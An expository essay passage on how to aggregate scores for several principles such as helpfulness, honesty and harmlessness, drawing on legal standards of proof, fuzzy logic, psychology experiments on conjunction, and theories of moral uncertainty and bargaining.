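American civil courts face a version of this problem. A plaintiff has to prove each element of a claim, for instance that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, to a probability above 0.5. If a claim has two elements and the plaintiff proves each to 0.6, the plaintiff wins. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.36, so the defendant has to pay on a claim that is probably false. Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox.

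Courts check every element against 0.5, which is the same as checking the lowest one, so in effect they use the minimum. Kevin Clermont, a law professor at Cornell, argues in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* (2018) that they are right to. On his account, which he first set out at length in *Death of Paradox* (2013), jurors form a degree of belief from the evidence rather than estimating the odds that an event took place. He holds that degrees of belief follow fuzzy logic, so a story is as believable as its least believable element.

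Clermont distinguishes degrees from probabilities. He explains that a 30% chance that Tom Cruise is tall differs from Cruise belonging to the set of tall men to degree 0.30, which would mean that he isn't very tall. But Clermont also holds that when nobody can ever discover the truth about a past event, a 60% belief that it happened can't be distinguished from a 0.60 degree of truth.

That step is the weak one, because whether a driver ran a red light is a yes-or-no matter even if no one will ever know, and Dubois and Prade's argument applies to such statements. Clermont himself quotes an example about Einstein's last words, which are lost because the nurse who heard them spoke no German. If someone believes to degree 0.5 that the words were about physics and to degree 0.5 that they weren't, taking the minimum gives a belief of 0.5 that they both were and weren't.

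Clermont also relies on belief functions, a theory that Glenn Shafer published in 1976. It allows a juror to believe an element to degree 0.40, disbelieve it to degree 0.20 and leave the remaining 0.40 uncommitted. Clermont would have the plaintiff win on that element, because belief exceeds disbelief. This is an attractive account of one element, but it doesn't support taking the minimum for two, because independent beliefs multiply in Shafer's theory. With two such elements, belief that both are true is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and belief that at least one is false is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.36, so the plaintiff would lose.

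Clermont says he has convinced "virtually no one in the legal academy". He reports that almost every law professor who considers the problem chooses the product, which he blames on their habit of treating each fact as simply true or false.

The product can also be wrong, because the elements may not be independent. Two elements at 0.6 each have a joint probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. It exceeds 0.5 if the second element is more than about 83% likely when the first is true, which is plausible when the same witness supports both. So the courts' practice is easiest to defend when there are only a few elements and they tend to be true or false together. With ten independent elements at 0.6 each, the probability that all are true is 0.006, while the minimum is still 0.6.

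Some legal elements are vague. Whether a driver was "negligent" may remain borderline after everyone agrees on what the driver did, and Schiffer's case for the minimum would apply there. Clermont points out that courts use the same standard of proof for vague findings and for historical facts, and he takes this as evidence that the law has accepted fuzzy logic throughout. One could equally conclude that courts apply one procedure to two different problems and that it suits only one of them.

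### How people judge "and"

Much of this argument rests on what seems reasonable to philosophers and lawyers. Psychologists and computer scientists have also asked larger groups of people to rate how well two descriptions fit the same thing, both separately and together.

Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno ran an early experiment of this kind in 1979, which Zimmermann recounts in his textbook. Sixty students in Aachen rated 20 things, from a nail to a wine barrel, as metal objects, as containers, and as metal containers (a single word in German). Each student took part in two sessions about three days apart, so that memory would affect the answers less. The experimenters had checked beforehand that the two qualities were unrelated and equally important. Four of the results show the pattern:

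| Object | Metal object | Container | Metal container | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | 0.552 | 0.804 | 0.674 | 0.552 | 0.444 |
| Baking tin | 0.908 | 0.419 | 0.517 | 0.419 | 0.380 |
| Car | 0.501 | 0.437 | 0.493 | 0.437 | 0.219 |
| Pram | 0.283 | 0.448 | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.127 |

On average, the combined ratings were 0.052 above the minimum and 0.134 above the product. Both differences were statistically significant, so the experimenters rejected both rules. For 15 of the 20 items, the combined rating exceeded the lower of the two separate ratings. No t-norm can produce this result, because a t-norm never exceeds its lowest input.

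Zimmermann and Zysno concluded that people let a good rating partly make up for a bad one, and in 1980 they proposed a "compensatory and":

$$(xy)^{1-\gamma}\,(x+y-xy)^{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is the product. At $\gamma = 1$ it is $x+y-xy$, the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, which is a form of "or". Between these values, a larger $\gamma$ allows more compensation. For response A's honesty of 0.95 and harmlessness of 0.40, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives 0.607, well above the lower score.

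Zimmermann and Zysno tested the formula on bank clerks who judge whether customers can repay a loan. They drew up a hierarchy of criteria with 18 clerks, including security and business behaviour, then wrote files for 50 invented applicants, all asking for 8,000 marks. The compensatory formula, with a weight for each criterion, predicted the clerks' ratings better than the other formulas tested, including the minimum and the weighted geometric mean. But they estimated $\gamma$ from the same ratings the formula was supposed to predict, which explains part of the good fit.

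Other formulas fit their earlier data about as well. Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004), in *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information*, reanalysed two data sets from 1980. In one, a weighted mix of the lower and the higher rating explained 94.2% of the variation in the combined ratings, compared with 92.5% for the compensatory formula. In the other, the product raised to a power explained 93.9%, compared with 91.7% for the compensatory formula.

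They then ran their own experiment, in which 60 students rated ellipses of various shapes and colours as circles, as green, and as green circles, and 25 more did the same with red. None of the three main t-norms fitted. A colour that students rated only 30% green on its own made a 46% green circle when the shape was a perfect circle. When the shape was a flat ellipse, itself rated 28% circular, the combination fell to 16%. Good shape made up for poor colour, in other words, but two poor qualities together counted for less than either alone. For the average ratings of green circles, the product raised to the power 0.68 worked as well as the compensatory formula, each explaining 97.1% of the variation. (A power of 0.5 would make it the geometric mean, which Fulfillment Priority Logic uses as an "and".)

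A mix of the lower and higher ratings best fit individual students' ratings, though it explained only about half the variation. Gediga and colleagues show how averaging across people can hide the rule each person follows. Suppose everyone's combined rating is two-thirds of the lower rating plus one-third of the higher. One person rates a thing 0.9 and 0.1, another rates it 0.1 and 0.9, and both give it a combined rating of 0.367. Both average ratings are 0.5, so the same rule applied to the averages predicts 0.5 instead. Reward models learn from many raters' pooled choices, so a rule that fits the models' scores may not describe any single rater.

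Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, tested a much wider range of rules. He used 490 pictures, showing 49 container shapes, from bowls to vases, in ten colours between green and blue. He analysed the answers of 205 people, each of whom saw 60 pictures and rated how strongly they agreed that each one represented a blue vase. He took the degrees of blueness and of being a vase from earlier studies, in which he and colleagues had calculated them from how similar people found the colours and shapes.

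| Rule for "blue vase" | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 41% |
| Product | 42% |
| Łukasiewicz | 42% |
| Plain average | 56% |
| Compensatory formula | 64% |
| Blueness and vase shape as separate predictors | 81% |

The three t-norms hardly differed, and the plain average beat them all. The compensatory formula worked best at $\gamma = 0.89$, much nearer to "or" than to "and". Unlike the fixed rules, the model with separate predictors allowed each participant different weights for colour and shape, so some of its lead probably comes from differences between people. Participants may also have been giving partial credit. Someone who moves the slider halfway for a green vase may mean that the picture is half right, not that "the vase is blue" is half true.

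Only Cremers and Kalvelyte's experiment clearly favours the minimum. They recruited 295 people online and gave each person one of twelve adjectives, such as "tall", with measurements for eight items. Participants first rated how well the adjective fitted each item and then judged four sentences about several items, such as "Students A and B are tall" or "All of the students are tall". If a person had rated two students 0.8 and 0.6, the minimum predicts a rating of 0.6 for the sentence about both, the product predicts 0.48 and Łukasiewicz predicts 0.4. The minimum did best overall. The three rules predicted borderline judgments equally well for sentences about two named items, but for sentences about three, the product and Łukasiewicz did worse than always guessing 0.5.

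Every sentence in that experiment applied one adjective to several things, and in that case the minimum is also the correct probability. The result therefore can't show whether people were combining degrees or reasoning about an unknown cutoff. Cremers and Kalvelyte suggest testing sentences such as "Ann is tall and rich", where combining degrees would still give the minimum but reasoning about unrelated cutoffs would give the product.

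The studies of metal containers, green circles and blue vases come closest to that test so far. They are also closer to the case of several principles, since honesty and harmlessness are different qualities of one response. Neither rule did well in any of the three, because people tended to let a high rating on one quality offset a low rating on the other. Such compensation may still be wrong for a reward, since a developer may have good reason to be stricter than someone describing a vase. A developer who wants nothing to offset poor harmlessness should collect a separate rating for each principle, because annotators who give one overall rating will probably have let other qualities offset it already.

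## Minimum and product as rules for choosing under uncertainty about moral theories

Suppose the three columns of scores for the drain answers come from rival moral theories. One theory judges an answer only by its helpfulness, another only by its honesty, and the third only by its harmlessness. A developer is sure that exactly one of them is correct, and has credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in them, respectively. Hardly anyone holds views this narrow, but they let us reuse the same scores.

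The probability that an answer is acceptable by the correct theory is then the weighted sum given earlier, $\sum_i c_i s_i$, which is 0.895 for A, 0.839 for C and 0.700 for B. The product would also require the answer to satisfy the two false theories. Unlike the product, the sum doesn't need the judgments to be independent, because only the correct theory's judgment counts.

### Where the argument for a sum can fail

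The argument assumes that exactly one theory on the list is correct. A developer could instead be unsure about each principle separately, and think that several of them may count at once. Suppose principle $i$ counts with probability $q_i$, independently of the others, and an answer must meet every principle that counts. If the judgments are independent too, the probability that it does so is

$$\prod_i \big(1 - q_i(1 - s_i)\big)$$

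The $q_i$ need not add up to 1. When each is 0.5, A comes first with 0.665, ahead of C with 0.657. When each is 0.9, C leads A by 0.434 to 0.420. Uncertainty about morality can therefore lead to something like a product, but the formula becomes the plain product only when every $q_i$ is 1, meaning the developer is certain that every principle counts.

The argument also uses the same credences for every answer, which Szabo and Modgil reject. In their example, a firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. One room holds an unconscious patient, and the other holds insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The robot has no time to work out how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism less credence when judging the insulin room than when judging the patient's room.

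Credences that vary in this way can reverse a ranking that every theory agrees on. Suppose two theories score one action at 0.9 and 0.5 and another at 0.8 and 0.4, so both prefer the first action. With credences of 0.1 and 0.9 for the first action and 0.9 and 0.1 for the second, the first action totals 0.54 and the second 0.76. Szabo and Modgil accept such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group disappears when the groups are merged. Because the robot is unsure about a matter of fact, the blockade, it could more simply lower the utilitarian score for the insulin room and leave the credences alone.

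Finally, the argument assumes that all failures are equally bad. If an unacceptable answer is ten times worse when the harmlessness theory is correct, that theory's credence should be multiplied by ten, and C then beats B and A. The result is still a sum, as under the standard rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. To get a minimum or a product from rival theories, developers have to reject averaging, either because they lack credences or out of caution.

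### The minimum without credences

Someone with no credences in the three theories cannot weight the scores by credence, but can still use the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for decisions under ignorance. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Under the three theories, that option is B. In *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, Dubois and Prade derive a more general rule that reduces to Wald's when ignorance is total.

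Giving every theory equal credence, the obvious alternative, makes the choice depend on how one counts theories. With three theories, A has the highest average score. If the harmlessness theory is split into two versions that score these answers identically, the averages over the four theories are 0.675 for A, 0.700 for B and 0.723 for C. The split changes the choice from A to C, whereas B has the highest minimum score in both cases.

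A different weakness of the minimum is that any theory on the list can decide the result. If we add a theory that gives unremarkable answers low scores, with 0.30 for B and 0.90 for the others, C wins. Someone who assigns credences to theories could give this one 0.001 and effectively ignore it. Without credences, they must either include it in full or leave it out, and leaving it out because it is implausible is already a judgment about credence.

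People who can't assign probabilities to moral theories can still use rules other than maximin. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) has the people responsible for a system rank the theories, with ties allowed. For each possible outcome of an action, the algorithm checks whether another action would have avoided breaching a theory and was less likely to breach it. It then picks the action least likely to lead to such foreseeable regret. This requires probabilities for the outcomes but not for the theories.

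### From the average to the minimum by growing caution

A developer who does have credences can still arrive at the minimum, as the extreme case of caution. The formula comes from work on a different problem. Developers sometimes train several reward models for the same purpose, because a response that exploits an error in one of them may not fool the rest. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask how to combine their rewards. They imagine an adversary who can change how probable each reward is, so as to make the response look worse, but who pays a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. With theories in place of reward models, the worst value the adversary can achieve is

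$$V_\beta = -\beta \log \sum_i c_i\, e^{-s_i/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the value is the ordinary average. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the value becomes the minimum. With equal credences, the drain answers come out as follows:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Best |
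|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (average) | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.747 | A |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.700 | 0.739 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.719 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.661 | B |
| Near 0 (minimum) | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.600 | B |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the adversary raises the credence in the harmlessness theory from 0.33 to 0.60 when judging A. B's value never changes, because its three scores are equal and no change of credences can lower their average.

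Credences matter less as caution grows. The formula implies that an answer's value can't exceed $s_i + \beta \log(1/c_i)$ for any theory $i$. If a theory with a credence of 0.02 gives an answer 0.10, the answer's value is at most 0.49 when $\beta = 0.1$ and at most 0.14 when $\beta = 0.01$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the theory's credence stops making a difference, provided it isn't zero.

Hahami and colleagues address errors in measuring one reward, so applying their formula to rival moral theories is an extension, and part of its justification no longer holds. When reward models built to measure the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong, and the response may be exploiting the error. Disagreement between moral theories is expected and does not indicate an error, since a low harmlessness score may correctly represent what the harmlessness theory implies. The rewards in Hahami and colleagues'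 setting also share a scale from the start, while a developer has to supply a common scale for the theories.

Even for reward models, Hahami and colleagues recommend the minimum only when there is no limit to how wrong a model might be. They cite experiments in which the minimum did worse than the average because the reward models were few or made similar errors. Their explanation is that the minimum ignores every reward except the lowest.

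One reason for caution applies specifically to moral theories. When a model answers millions of prompts, unlucky guesses about facts tend to cancel out, but a mistaken moral theory is mistaken on every prompt, so the losses don't cancel. This supports some risk aversion but doesn't establish how much, and the minimum is the most risk-averse rule possible.

### The product as an average of logarithms

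Averaging the logarithms of the scores, instead of the scores themselves, leads to a product:

$$\sum_i c_i \log s_i = \log \prod_i s_i^{\,c_i}$$

This rule raises each score to the power of the credence in its theory. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A gets 0.871, C 0.817 and B 0.700, so it picks A. If the three credences were equal, it would pick C, as the unweighted product does.

The weighted product is a mean, so an answer that scores 0.7 on every theory gets 0.7. This suits the uncertainty reading, because if all the theories agree on 0.7, it makes no difference which of them is correct. The plain product of three such scores, 0.343, would be absurd. In training, adding the log scores instead of averaging them also lets the model move further from the base model. With three theories, the sum is three times the average, so using it has the same effect as averaging the log scores and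 cutting the penalty for drifting from the base model to a third.

In the derivation by Wang and colleagues, the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good. If exactly one theory is correct, that probability is $\sum_i c_i s_i$, so the reward should be $\log \sum_i c_i s_i$, the logarithm of the average. This ranks the answers to a prompt exactly as the sum does. The product requires taking logarithms before averaging, so the derivation does not justify it under this assumption.

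It therefore needs its own defence, usually some form of risk aversion. The logarithm makes every doubling of a score equally valuable, so raising a score from 0.01 to 0.02 is worth as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. That is hard to accept if the scores are probabilities, because the first change prevents one failure in a hundred and the second prevents fifty.

How cautious the product is depends on whether one uses plain or log scores. Replacing plain scores with log scores in Hahami and colleagues' formula changes the least cautious value from the average to the weighted product, while the most cautious is still the minimum. The average, weighted product and minimum are all power means, like the "and" in El Mabsout and colleagues' logic, but with credences instead of equal weights. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) use weighted power means to train language models on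 several objectives. Their weights represent how important each objective is to people, and they propose learning the weights from how often people mention it. The formula would also work with credences as weights.

Under the weighted product, a low credence limits the effect of an extreme theory, but not if its score is 0. With a credence of 0.01, a score of 0.01 reduces the total by less than 5%, but a score of exactly 0 reduces it to 0, as it would with any nonzero credence. Under the average, a theory with a credence of 0.01 can change the total by at most 0.01, because the scores lie between 0 and 1.

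### Bargaining between theories

The product also appears in bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should settle on the agreement with the highest product of gains, each measured from what the party would get if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as the parties and choose the option $a$ that maximizes

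$$\prod_i \big(t_i(a) - d_i\big)^{c_i}$$

where $t_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of the option according to theory $i$ and $d_i$ is the theory's disagreement point, the level it would get without an agreement. If $t_i$ is the score and every $d_i$ is 0, this is the weighted product.

The product's main attraction is that it needs no common unit across theories. Suppose the harmlessness scores should have been three times as large, giving A, B and C scores of 1.20, 2.10 and 1.95. With equal credences, the average now picks C instead of A. The minimum now picks A instead of B, because harmlessness is no longer A's lowest score, so making harm count for more has favoured the least safe answer. The product still picks C, because tripling every harmlessness score triples every product. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the product's choice either, provided they divide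 the theory's credence between them, because $x^{0.1}x^{0.2} = x^{0.3}$.

The product does need a disagreement point, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so no fact settles where it lies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including the worst result each theory could get from the available options and the result of doing nothing. In the drain example, the choice affects the outcome. Each answer is the worst of the three on some theory, so measuring gains from the worst result gives every answer a product of 0. If the disagreement point is instead 0.5, the score of a response that only matches its reference, A drops out because it scores below 0.5 on harmlessness, and B beats C by 0.0080 to 0.0074.

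Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further objections to their own proposal. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories:

| Option | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
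| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she treats this as one decision, bargaining leads her to let two people die and fund work to reduce extinction risk, so she follows each theory on the issue to which it gives more weight. If she takes the decisions separately, bargaining leads her to toss a coin for each. Nobody can consider all of life's decisions together, so a rule whose results depend on how one groups them is hard to use. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same results either way, as long as the two issues are separate according to the theories.

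The other objection concerns James, who is torn between a charity for poor people and one for animals. Under bargaining, he divides his money in proportion to his credences, which many people find appealing. But a weighted coin toss to decide which charity gets the whole sum is equally good under bargaining, because the toss and the split have the same expected value on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be equally happy to toss a coin.

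That objection doesn't apply to training on log scores, because the logarithm is taken before averaging. Suppose one model alternates between answers that score 0.9 and 0.1 on two theories and answers that score 0.1 and 0.9, while another always scores 0.45 on both. Bargaining averages over the answers first, which gives the alternating model 0.5 on each theory and ranks it higher. Training on log scores ranks the steady model higher, because the geometric mean of the alternating model's two scores is only 0.3 for each answer. The drawback is that the logarithm also penalizes ordinary gambles about facts. A developer who was certain of one risk-neutral theory would still train a model that avoided gambles acceptable under that theory. Xiong and Singh define their combined reward answer by answer, but their algorithm averages each objective over the model's answers before combining them, as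 bargaining does.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism better, though not completely. Fanaticism occurs when a theory with tiny credence determines the choice because the stakes are enormous if it is true. In their example, someone is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes her life to them because there are about $10^{19}$ of them. Scores between 0 and 1 already rule out enormous stakes, so bargaining gives a developer who uses them little extra protection against fanaticism. But putting every theory on a scale from 0 to 1 is itself a decision about how much the stakes under each theory matter.

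### What people consider the best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's idea of a compromise is closer to the sum or the product. They asked American adults recruited online to advise a local health department on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one case, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

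Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts, in which the sum's choice covers the largest area, or three-dimensional boxes, in which the product's choice has the largest volume. There were 102 participants in each condition. Where the two rules disagreed, they answered as follows:

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bars (area) | 76% | 12% |
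| Boxes (volume) | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

The product did better than the sum even when participants saw bar charts, which should have helped the sum. It also did better than the minimum and than a sum with a penalty for inequality, wherever these rules disagreed with it. The answers given without charts are less reliable, because when the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, only 42% of those participants chose it, compared with 33% for random guessing.

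How often the rules disagree depends on the setting. Moore and colleagues found that the rules would give different verdicts in 15% of the cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values for and against an action with a weight for each, but in only 0.7% of the cases in Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars.

This is good evidence that people asked for a compromise between groups dislike leaving one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about moral uncertainty, which Moore and colleagues leave to future work. A group that gets only $1 off its medical bills loses out, but an answer's low score on a moral theory wrongs nobody if the theory is false. The study is more relevant when the weights are shares of a population, as in Szabo and Modgil's use of credences, because people who hold a theory may have a claim to be heard even if the theory is wrong.

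### A minimum weighted by plausibility

Some formulas fit both readings at once. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, study a minimum that takes account of how plausible each possibility is. In place of credences, each theory gets a possibility $\pi_i$ between 0 and 1. The most plausible theory gets 1, and the others need not add up to anything in particular. The value of an option is

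$$\min_i \max(1 - \pi_i,\; s_i)$$

The term $1-\pi_i$ is a floor below which theory $i$ can't lower an option's value. If every theory is fully possible, the floors are 0 and the rule is maximin. Suppose instead that the helpfulness and honesty theories have a possibility of 1 and the harmlessness theory has 0.5. A's value is then 0.50, B's is 0.70 and C's is 0.60. Once the possibility of the harmlessness theory falls below 0.3, A's value exceeds B's.

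In fuzzy logic, the same formula is a conjunction, with the minimum as "and" and the maximum as "or". It gives the degree to which, for every theory, either the theory is implausible or the option is good according to it. It also fixes a defect in Bellman and Zadeh's rule, under which a barely credible theory counts as much as any other. Here, a theory with a possibility of 0.02 contributes a value of at least 0.98, so it almost never determines the minimum.

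Dubois and colleagues derive this rule from conditions on how a person ranks options, as Leonard Savage did for expected utility in 1954. The condition that brings in pessimism is that if two options are each better than a third, an option that gets the worse of their two results on every theory must also be better than the third. Averaging the drain answers' scores with equal credences breaks this condition. A and C both beat B, but taking the worse of A's and C's scores on each theory gives 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, whose average of 0.65 is below B's 0.70. Few people would find the condition obvious in this case, so the derivation shows what someone who uses the minimum has to accept more than it gives a reason to use it.

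They must also give up Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same result in some circumstances, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. If two answers score 0.95 and 0.70 for helpfulness and both score 0.80 for harmlessness, the minimum rule ranks the more helpful one higher. If both instead score 0.40 for harmlessness, the rule ranks them equally, though the difference in helpfulness is unchanged.

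The formula compares possibilities with scores directly, so it has to be meaningful to say that a possibility of 0.3 offsets a score of 0.7. Dubois and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They report that methods without it either fail to choose between many options or lead to very risky choices.

### One uncertain target or several

Probabilities of reaching a target provide another link between the readings, and this one explains when to add and when to multiply. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that Savage's conditions fit two descriptions of a person equally well. The person may be maximizing expected utility, or may be maximizing the probability of reaching a target whose exact level is unknown. The utility of a result $x$ is then the probability that $x$ is good enough:

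$$U(x) = P(x \ge T)$$

where $T$ is the unknown target. A score for honesty can accordingly be both a utility and a probability. It is how good the answer is by the standard of honesty, and also the chance that it meets a standard nobody can state precisely.

Bordley and LiCalzi then consider groups. The members of a university department may share one target, such as a place among the country's top five, but disagree about how many publications that takes. Their probabilities are then opinions about the same event, and a standard way to pool them is a weighted average. In other groups, each member has a separate target. If a result must meet every target to be acceptable, and the targets are independent, the probability of success is the product of the members' probabilities. The same product applies to one person choosing a house that must have an acceptable price, location and facilities.

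Rival moral theories resemble the department with one target, because there is one correct standard and the theories are different opinions about what it is. Principles that all apply resemble the requirements for the house. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* states that with several attributes, unlike with one, some utility functions can't be expressed as probabilities of reaching targets, so the translation doesn't cover every way of valuing several principles together.

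A group may not know at first which situation it is in. Bordley and LiCalzi describe a company whose finance officer thinks success depends only on profit, whose operations officer thinks it depends only on innovation, and whose sales officer thinks it depends only on market share. If only one of them is right, the chance of success is a weighted average of the chances of reaching the three targets. But in discussion they may find that they all want the company to prosper in the long run, and agree that this requires all three. The chance of success is then the product of the three chances, if the targets are independent, and the officers no longer need credences in one another's views.

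## Cases in which the two readings give different answers

The company officers in the last example switch from an average to a product once they find that they all want profit, innovation and market share. A developer with a list of principles likewise has to decide whether only one of them is the correct standard or all of them apply together.

### Rival theories and compatible principles

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who has to choose a charity proposal to fund. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts every sentient creature. These theories contradict each other, so at most one is correct. Cash for poor communities is worth 10 on both theories. Leaflets promoting veganism are worth 0 if only humans count and 20 if animals count too. Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals is worth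 9 if only humans count and 15 if animals count too. If his credences are equal and these numbers are comparable across the theories, the expected values are 10 for the cash, 10 for the leaflets and 12 for eradicating the disease. Abdullah should then fund the disease project, although neither theory ranks it first.

A developer can be certain that an answer about drains should be both helpful and honest, so helpfulness and honesty are not rival theories. Credences in rival theories add up to at most 1, so someone who is 90% sure that honesty counts and 90% sure that harmlessness counts can't regard them as rivals.

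The two readings give different answers when the developer adds a criterion. Suppose the new criterion is brevity, on which B scores 0.90. If brevity is a fourth requirement, B has one more way to fail, so its product falls from 0.343 to 0.309, while its minimum stays at 0.70. B's average rises from 0.70 to 0.75 if brevity is instead a fourth theory with equal credence, because the other three then have less credence.

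### Certainty that one theory is correct

Suppose the developer becomes certain that the honesty theory is correct and the other two are false. On the uncertainty reading, the developer should pick A, which scores 0.95 for honesty. But B still has the highest unweighted minimum, and C, the least honest of the three answers, still has the highest unweighted product, because neither formula takes credences as an input.

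With a credence of 1 in honesty, the average and the credence-weighted product both equal the honesty score, so A ranks first under both. If the developer is less certain and splits the remaining credence equally between the other two theories, A has the highest average until the credence in honesty falls to about 0.29, C has the highest below that, and B never does.

On the joint-satisfaction reading, a developer who is certain that honesty is the only requirement should delete the other two principles, and every formula then selects A. More often, a developer is certain that honesty counts but doesn't think it is the only requirement. That developer keeps all three principles and still has to choose between the minimum and the product.

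### Listing a principle twice

If a developer lists honesty twice by mistake, the product's choice changes from C to A, while the minimum's stays the same:

| Response | Minimum, either way | Product, honesty once | Product, honesty twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.361 | 0.343 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.343 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.386 | 0.232 |

Neither reading justifies the change. On the joint-satisfaction reading, the second entry adds no new requirement, so A's honesty should still count as 0.95, not 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

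On the uncertainty reading, the developer should split the credence in honesty between the two copies, which leaves the average and the credence-weighted product unchanged.

Not every rule for moral uncertainty passes this test. Gustafsson discusses My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most likely. MacAskill and Ord object with the case of Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in a form of utilitarianism that permits the killing and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory she finds most likely is now the one that forbids the killing, so the rule forbids it too, although both versions of utilitarianism permit it.

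Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answer that two theories count as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord reply that this divides people's credences too finely. Someone might have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of a rival view, all of which condemn an act that utilitarianism permits. My Favourite Theory would then recommend an act that the person is 98% sure is wrong.

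Real lists of principles more often contain near-duplicates, such as "be honest" and "don't mislead". Developers who require both need to know how often raters' judgments on the two agree. If the two are rival accounts of honesty, developers need to decide how much credence to give each.

### A score of zero

A fourth answer, D, scores 0.99 for helpfulness, 0.99 for honesty and 0 for harmlessness. Its minimum and its product are both 0, so it ranks below the other three. This ranking is right if harmlessness is a requirement that nothing can offset.

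Suppose instead that harmlessness is a rival theory with a credence of 0.02, and the other two theories have 0.49 each. D's average is then 0.970, which is higher than A's 0.939. D's score of 0 on harmlessness lowers its average by at most 0.02, the credence in that theory.

The credence-weighted product also gives D a total of 0, so a rule with a veto isn't necessarily a conjunction. The two readings differ more clearly when a score is slightly above 0. A sigmoid score never reaches 0, and if D's harmlessness reward is ten points below the reference's, its harmlessness score is 0.000045. The plain product still puts D far below the others, but the credence-weighted product gives D 0.811, behind A's 0.934 and ahead of C and B.

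Expected choiceworthiness can also produce a veto if there is no limit to how bad an act can be on a theory. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can tell a lie that saves ten lives. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth +9.9, and 1% sure of an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If the lie is infinitely bad on that theory, the lie's expected value is minus infinity, so by this rule Doug should let the ten people die.

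MacAskill and Ord add that Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten die. Both of his options are then infinitely bad in expectation, so the rule can't rank them. They don't regard this problem as special to moral theories, because infinite stakes also cause it under factual uncertainty, for instance about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven.

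They also suggest that Doug may have lined up the two scales wrongly when he assumed that the theories agree on the value of a life. If the theories agree instead that a lie counts as −1, then lying to save ten people is worth a net 99 on utilitarianism (100 for the lives, minus 1 for the lie). On absolutism it is worth −1, and saved lives only break ties. Lying is then the better choice as long as Doug's credence in utilitarianism on this scale is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

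### What new evidence does to a weight

Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, discusses the philosopher Michael Smith's view that value judgments can vary in how confident people are in them, how stable that confidence is when people learn new things, and how important they consider the matter. Confidence and importance affect choices independently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine, 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly fond of the taste. That person may well have reason to avoid meat, although they think eating it is probably fine.

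Suppose a developer gives harmlessness 35% of the weight and then learns that many users have small children at home. If the weight represents importance, the developer should raise it, perhaps to 40%, at which point C has the highest average instead of A. If the weight is a credence, the developer should keep it at 35% and revise the harmlessness theory's choiceworthiness numbers instead. A good philosophical argument against that theory would lower the credence without changing those numbers.

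The stability of a credence matters for later decisions. Two developers may both have a credence of 0.35 in the harmlessness theory, one after years of study and the other on a hunch. They should choose the same answer today, but the second has more to gain from further study before fixing the weights of a model that will answer millions of prompts.

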